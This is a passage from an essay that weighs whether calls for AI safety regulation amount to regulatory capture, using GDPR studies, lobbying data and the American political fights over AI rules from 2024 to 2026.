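The best evidence that broad rules can hurt small firms comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law drove about a third of the available apps out of the store and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide to enter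 the market, the paper estimated that the law reduces both app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run.

*Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that entry of new apps fell by 47 percent and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. This weakens the objection that the missing apps may have been ones nobody wanted, because the number of successes would hardly have changed if the law had discouraged only hopeless projects.

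Fewer apps doesn't necessarily mean that large companies gained, but *Privacy and Market Concentration* examined that question directly. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology vendors, such as those that place advertising, were used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

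In the working paper, Johnson and colleagues report that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. This suggests that the changes were caused partly by fear of enforcement, not just by the cost of compliance. A website owner worried about a fine may drop an unfamiliar supplier and keep Google, even if the unfamiliar supplier obeys the law.

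Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that a well-meant rule can help incumbents. They support the accusers' economic claim much better than Andreessen's remark about how much banks grew after Dodd-Frank does, but some of their findings apply to AI better than others.

These findings apply best to rules that cover companies of every size, such as duties on anyone who uses AI to screen job applicants or decide on loans, and poorly to a rule like SB 53, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue. Many of the apps that left Google's store presumably cost little to build and earned little, so a modest new cost was enough to drive them out. It would not drive out a company that can pay for a frontier training run.

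Exempting startups from safety rules might not stop the rules from favouring large companies. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a large developer with an audited safety framework and a startup that the law exempts from having one. The hospital may prefer the large developer because its own lawyers consider that choice safer. The law would then favour the large company even though the startup had no compliance costs. However, the startup could adopt a framework voluntarily, and some hospitals would have asked for one even without the law.

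The app study also doesn't settle whether the GDPR was a good law. Janßen and colleagues say only that it substantially reduced innovation, whatever its privacy benefits. Neither study shows that Google or Facebook wanted the law.

### Research on how AI companies influence policy

To learn what companies ask for, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who watch them lobby. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Two of the 17 interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at advocacy groups, foundations and think tanks, four of them in Europe. The interviewer showed each person a table of ways industries influence government and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

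Agenda-setting, which includes everything a company does to shape which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and panels, came up in 13. Influence over academics, who depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in 10, and companies' control of information about their own models in nine. The social and technical standing of company executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were already important, although the interviews took place before the super PACs. These counts are of how many people named each channel and don't measure how well it worked.

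Most examples of agenda-setting are arguments against regulation. Interviewees said that companies told officials the United States had to avoid rules to win an AI race with China, or that open source was too important to the economy to restrict. One interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and said that people who really build AI are not afraid of it. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, the accusers rightly doubted the sincerity of executives who asked for rules but misjudged what those executives wanted.

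Some experts worried that when companies publish their own safety policies, as Anthropic did in 2023, they determine what a later law will require. This kind of agenda-setting does resemble what the accusation describes, and SB 53 is a fairly good example of it. Whether it is objectionable depends on how good the copied policies are.

In the interviews, one European expert said that the industry had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act with a broad exemption for open source and a higher compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have reason to lobby for a lower threshold.

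Later research has mostly produced similar findings. The AI Accountability Lab studied news coverage from 2023 to 2025 and sorted cases of industry influence into 27 patterns. The most common involved portraying regulation as an obstacle, such as by claiming that "regulation stifles innovation" or complaining about red tape. Cases of companies avoiding existing laws, including antitrust and copyright laws, were also common. The counts partly reflect what journalists found interesting, and the sample did not cover American state laws, where Anthropic had the most success in asking for rules.

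*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the assumptions about AI that senators and witnesses shared in six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and Altman proposed licensing at one of them. A company could influence senators by shaping how they imagine AI. The four questions would not detect this influence, because the company wouldn't need to ask for a particular rule. It is also very hard to prove, since senators may share a company's assumption simply because it is true.

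### Federal lobbying totals

Technology companies disclosed $85.6 million in federal lobbying spending in 2024, up from $68 million the year before, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Meta spent the most, followed by Amazon with $17.6 million. OpenAI spent $1.7 million, up from $260,000 in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz, which published its Little Tech Agenda in 2024 and said startups had no voice in Washington, also spent $1.7 million.

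The table adds figures for 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One is a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's total for 2025 comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes in these sources.

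| Company | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.2 million | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet | About $14.9 million | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $10.3 million | $10.1 million | $3.0 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $5.0 million | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.7 million | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | About $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $2.0 million |

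Safety groups spent far less on lobbying than Meta, which spent about $530,000 every eight days in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a nonprofit that advocates rules for AI, reported spending $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024. The Center for AI Policy, which had supported Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing framework, spent $531,720 from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1.

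The two groups did have experienced people. One of the lobbyists for Americans for Responsible Innovation had been Senator Amy Klobuchar's chief of staff, and another had worked in the White House budget office. Cruz complained about former company employees in government, whereas these lobbyists had left government to lobby for safety rules. Companies also hire former government employees, and they hire more of them than the safety groups do.

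*Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure was more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups did 82 percent of the hiring. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63. Andreessen Horowitz hired 42, nearly as many as Google's 45, and the National Venture Capital Association hired 31. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 biggest employers of AI lobbyists. Much of the hiring had little to do with frontier models, because hospitals, banks and weapons makers also lobby on AI.

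The labs have been catching up in lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and again outspent OpenAI. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta still spent the most of any large technology company that quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

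Anthropic, the lab most in favour of regulation, now spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, which gives some support to people who worry about Anthropic's influence. But a spending total covers everything a company lobbies on. Anthropic's subjects in the spring of 2026 included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, while Meta's and Google's spending also covers children's safety, privacy and taxes.

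The filings also don't show which side a lobbyist took. Americans for Responsible Innovation described its subject as "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", which a company lobbying against every AI bill in Congress could also have truthfully written.

Even the lobbying totals are inexact. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that an organisation's own figure is supposed to include what it paid outside lobbying firms, which also file reports, so adding the two counts some money twice. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, whereas Issue One's figures for the three add up to $4.4 million. Different treatment of outside firms might explain the gap. Because the sources differ this much, a small difference between two companies is weak grounds for an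 argument.

Lobbying may no longer be the main way AI money reaches politics. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggests that super PACs and gifts, such as those for President Trump's White House ballroom, may achieve more than traditional lobbying. The Brockmans and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $75 million, 25 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, more than six times what it spent on lobbying that year. Lobbying totals also omit the fellowships and research that safety philanthropies pay for, so they understate that side's influence as well.

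Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, given Anthropic's donation, but it is close to the truth for 2024, when Meta was the biggest spender and Anthropic spent less than a million dollars on lobbying.

### Rules that help incumbents and rules they asked for

The accusation of capture holds only if a rule would favour large companies and those companies wanted it. Very few of the disputed rules clearly meet both conditions.

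| Rule | Smaller rivals it would burden | What the large labs wanted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk status for all general-purpose models in the EU | Any small company that makes such a model | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied against it |
| Licences for the most capable models | New frontier developers, and many more if the threshold is low | OpenAI asked for them in 2023 and opposed prior approval by 2025 |
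| SB 1047 | Startups that rely on open-weight models, if developers stop publishing them | OpenAI and Google opposed it, and Anthropic asked for a weaker bill |
| Mandatory labels for AI content in California | Companies without a good watermark | OpenAI supported them |
| SB 53 | Almost none | Anthropic supported it |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Chinese developers, and American startups if they lose Chinese models | Anthropic asked for them |

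The accusation of regulatory capture best fits the limits on chips and distillation, and it may also fit the watermarking bill. Whether it fits licensing depends on a threshold that nobody set.

New York's RAISE Act shows how the industry's position can shift as legislators change a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. The industry group Leading the Future came to support the bill only after these changes, so its support doesn't show that the industry had wanted a safety law.

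The two problems also need different remedies. If a rule hurts small companies, legislators can add an exemption, a cost threshold or help with compliance, regardless of who proposed the rule. If companies have too much influence over what a rule says, an exemption for startups won't help, because the companies may have used that influence to weaken the rule for everybody. Wei and colleagues instead recommend more technical expertise inside government, research funding from outside the industry, stricter disclosure and ethics requirements, and better access to policymakers for civil society groups. The Republican senators and investors who complained of capture in 2024 mostly wanted fewer AI rules, which would protect startups from compliance costs but not make Congress less dependent on the companies' experts.

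## How the accusation changed what AI safety meant to Republicans

By 2026 many Republicans were arguing about whose side safety advocates were on, rather than whether the costs and thresholds in safety rules hurt small companies. Different speakers called advocates fronts for Big Tech, censors, allies of Biden or employees of a liberal billionaire. These complaints had separate origins, and some were older than the dispute over AI, but the accusation of regulatory capture let people make them all at once.

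### Big Tech, bias, Biden and donors

In 2024, a Republican who attacked Google and then opposed rules for Google's AI could look inconsistent. Linking AI safety to Big Tech removed this apparent inconsistency because, as Wright points out, the leaders of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were saying that AI needed regulation. A vote against AI rules could therefore pass as a vote against Big Tech, and was much easier than breaking up Google.

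Claims of political bias won the accusation support from people who cared little about whether new companies could enter the market. It helped that AI companies use "safety" to mean both stopping a model from helping somebody build a weapon and stopping it from producing offensive or discriminatory material. When Google's Gemini depicted Vikings and America's founders as black, conservatives saw the second kind of safety work going wrong. Vance's posts that March blamed AI safety efforts in general.

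Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican in the House, made a similar charge against the government. Her *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* cites a February 2024 report in which her subcommittee accused the National Science Foundation of paying universities and nonprofits to develop AI tools for censoring speech. Those grants concerned online speech, so they are not evidence about biological weapons or models that escape control. But conservatives remembered that the big platforms had banned Trump in 2021, and they believed censorship had already happened to them, whereas AI catastrophe was still a forecast.

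In Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration required developers to report on weapons risks and directed agencies to guard against discrimination by AI. Because both were in one order, an opponent could attack it for its politics on race and get rid of the reporting rule too.

The accusation was hardest to apply to the researchers and nonprofit staff who sell no AI, and accusers addressed this by linking them to wealthy donors. In 2023 the link rested on Open Philanthropy's funding of congressional fellows. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, published in The Patriot Post in September 2026, gives a much fuller version. It begins by quoting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". According to the column, the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive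 money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon had also held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another investor, who has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Erickson concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that wants Anthropic regulated.

This argument is better than the one about fellows, because Tallinn and Moskovitz would gain if a rule protected Anthropic from competition. But both men were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Coxon's warning was also bad publicity for a company about to go public. The column mentions a report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors, so it would be odd for its owners to fund that backlash.

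The column makes two other mistakes. It predicts that under an approval process based on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not, but a startup below the threshold would not need approval. It also credits Moskovitz with leading Anthropic's first big funding round, which Tallinn led. Erickson discloses at the end that he had Claude, Anthropic's model, write the piece and made only a few edits.

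### Trump's position from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Trump called AI "the most dangerous thing out there of anything" and "so scary", in what Wright thinks may have been Trump's first public comment on the subject. By July he had the support of several technology investors. Ben Horowitz recalled him saying at dinner that AI was very scary, "but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would. Trump still thought AI was dangerous, but competition with China, not OpenAI's market power, had given him a reason to hurry.

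That month the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, claiming that it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Republicans said they would instead support AI development based on free speech and human flourishing. The passage does not mention incumbents or small companies.

Trump kept the promise on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, with an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's presidential actions. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the later steps, including an AI Action Plan, an order to promote AI exports and, in December 2025, an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

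The administration changed direction in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in software and help exploit them. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that several leading developers had agreed to give it early access to their models, according to EY. Some officials even wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to a Washington Examiner essay that criticized this as a "disorienting pivot".

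SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had drafted an order asking developers to give the government access to certain models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2.

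Under the final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

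Scientific American nonetheless described the order as a drastic shift (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Unlike Biden's reporting requirement, Trump's review is voluntary, but it lets the government use the model itself before release. The review also applies according to what a model can do, with no exemption based on computing power or revenue, so it could cover a startup whose model is unusually good at hacking.

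The order told officials to design the review with AI developers, and the administration finished the design in August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this but gave no details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy about how the government tests for hacking is understandable, but the order also lets developers and officials together choose which "trusted partners" get a powerful model early, and early access could be worth a lot to those companies. Anyone worried about capture has more reason to worry about rules that officials settle privately with the leading labs than about a published bill like SB 1047.

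### How much the argument mattered

Besides making their argument to Trump, the accusers gave money, held fundraisers and warned about China. Their party also disliked regulation in general. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) lists the motives for blocking state AI laws as "conservative ideology, cash, and China". That is an opponent's judgement, but it fits the reasons Republicans gave. The platform mentioned innovation and left-wing ideas, Trump mentioned China, and the June 2026 order criticises "overly burdensome regulation".

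The rules Republicans fought are better evidence of their motives than their stated reasons. If they had mainly feared for small companies, they could have accepted rules that exempted those companies. Trump revoked a reporting duty that would hardly have affected startups. His administration then set out to challenge state AI laws as a group, although California's SB 53 largely spares small companies. General opposition to regulation explains both decisions better than concern about incumbents does.

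There is some evidence that the accusers had influence. Vance became vice president and Sacks became the president's adviser on AI. The delay in May 2026 suggests that Sacks could still affect an order after leaving his post, and the final text excludes licensing, the policy that the capture argument was best suited to attack. But the accusers also had money and personal access, so their influence may not have come from the argument. EY attributes the shelving of an earlier draft to worries about innovation, which may be unrelated to capture.

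The capture argument probably had little effect on the decision to repeal Biden's order, since almost any Republican president would have repealed it. It may have done more to persuade populists who distrusted technology companies to accept a policy that most of those companies liked.

Not everyone on the right was persuaded by the accusation. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes growing nervousness among Republicans in 2025 about a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation. Later that year, some Republican state leaders helped delay Trump's order against state AI laws. The order threatened rules in Utah and Texas as well as in California. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's conservative essay *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* argued that conservatives have always passed laws to protect families, wages and national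 security when markets failed to.

### Critics on the left and in the centre

People with no sympathy for Trump made the accusation too, sometimes with more economic detail. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that no lab can stop spending on the next model and simply collect profits from the last one. When Anthropic last shipped a major update, he writes, OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude almost overnight. The labs could escape by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and customers could still turn to Chinese open-weight models, which are only about four months behind. In his view, fear of superintelligence solves both problems because it could persuade the government to permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models.

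Unlike Andreessen or Cruz, Doctorow explains why a leading company might want everyone, including itself, to slow down. His evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI want to collude in this way is weaker. He cites collusion among older technology companies, such as Google's payments to Apple to stay out of the search market, which shows only that such deals happen. The two labs also haven't behaved quite as he predicts. OpenAI signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and Amodei stopped short of asking for a ban on Chinese ones.

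Most critics on the left wanted strict rules written by someone other than the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry police itself. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, was more worried about the campaign to portray regulation as useless bureaucracy, and saw early signs of it in the last months of the Biden administration.

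Third Way, a centre-left think tank, came closer to the Republican position. In its 2025 memo *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, Sexton told lawmakers to oppose limits on open-source AI and licensing that "would entrench an incumbent advantage". But he also warned that terrorists might use AI to cause catastrophic harm and that "rogue AI itself poses security challenges", and he wanted the government to help companies check that their models act in human interests. His position shows that a person can accept the competition argument against licensing without concluding that safety advocates are working for somebody else.

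### The reaction to "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that the companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing development, but did not ask for a licence, an audit or a limit on open models.

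*Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that company employees organised the statement with help from two AI policy nonprofits. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, according to Axios. Scott objects that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable, because officials would need them to define the dangers and write the rules. This worry is reasonable even if every signatory was sincere. But the signatories included John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, the kind of startup that a cartel of leading labs would presumably want to keep out.

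Conservative outlets paid more attention to Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which gave them more to object to. The employees had asked for tools, whereas Amodei wanted Congress to require outside audits and thought the government should at least enable talks between competitors, which antitrust law might otherwise restrict. Sacks replied that the labs were trying to form a cartel. The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026) argued that companies can gain an advantage from regulation they help to write. Vance said that the companies' "begging" felt "a bit of a Trojan horse", although IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name any company or explain what the companies hoped to gain.

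Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word because big business created these regulations and so already controlled them. His argument is closer to Stigler's theory than most versions of the accusation are, and it doesn't require the accuser to show that an agency once served the public and then stopped.

Other commentators took the accusation well beyond economics. The conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway, quoted in LaChance's *Mollie Hemingway* (2026), said that the people behind the alarm about AI wanted control "for a post-Trump environment", so that they could censor others and keep competitors out for decades. Dean Ball's past work for Trump did not prevent the accusation. When he joined Biden's former adviser Ben Buchanan in June to ask Congress for independent audits of AI developers, The Dossier's *The Federal AI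 Moat* accused Anthropic of "selling regulatory capture" as bipartisan wisdom.

An October article in The American Conservative reversed the 2024 accusation. *For Progressives, Big Tech is Becoming the New Big Oil* (Bokhari, 2026) argues that progressives vilified the oil industry after it moved towards the Republicans, and that they are now doing the same to technology companies, which have made peace with Trump. The article treats warnings of an AI apocalypse as a weapon against Big Tech, whereas Republicans in 2024 had called them a weapon that Big Tech used against startups. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since an industry would be unlikely to spread a fear that its enemies were using to destroy it. But both make safety advocates the Republicans' opponents, and by then that conclusion seems to have mattered more than the reasoning behind it.

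By December the accusation was familiar enough to repeat without argument. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), a short item on a general political news site, quotes an Axios column about the labs' latest pleas for limits, then adds one line suggesting that "perhaps they just want regulation to cement their market position". The item offers no evidence and mentions no particular rule.

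### Whether the danger is real

Safety advocates object that the label lets their opponents avoid the question of whether AI is dangerous. In his column, for example, Erickson traces money from donors to nonprofits to a viral post, but never considers whether AI companies are close to automating their own research or what would happen if they did. The answers to those questions do not depend on whether Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

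The accusers answer that the companies' conduct shows how seriously they take the danger. Sacks told the labs to slow down if they were so worried, and *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented this argument as decisive. The employees' statement had already addressed it by saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In December Amodei partly took up the challenge. In a second essay on pacing, he proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors, and Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This may be a small sacrifice, but Anthropic made it without a law requiring it. Whether the limit becomes law will depend partly on Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.
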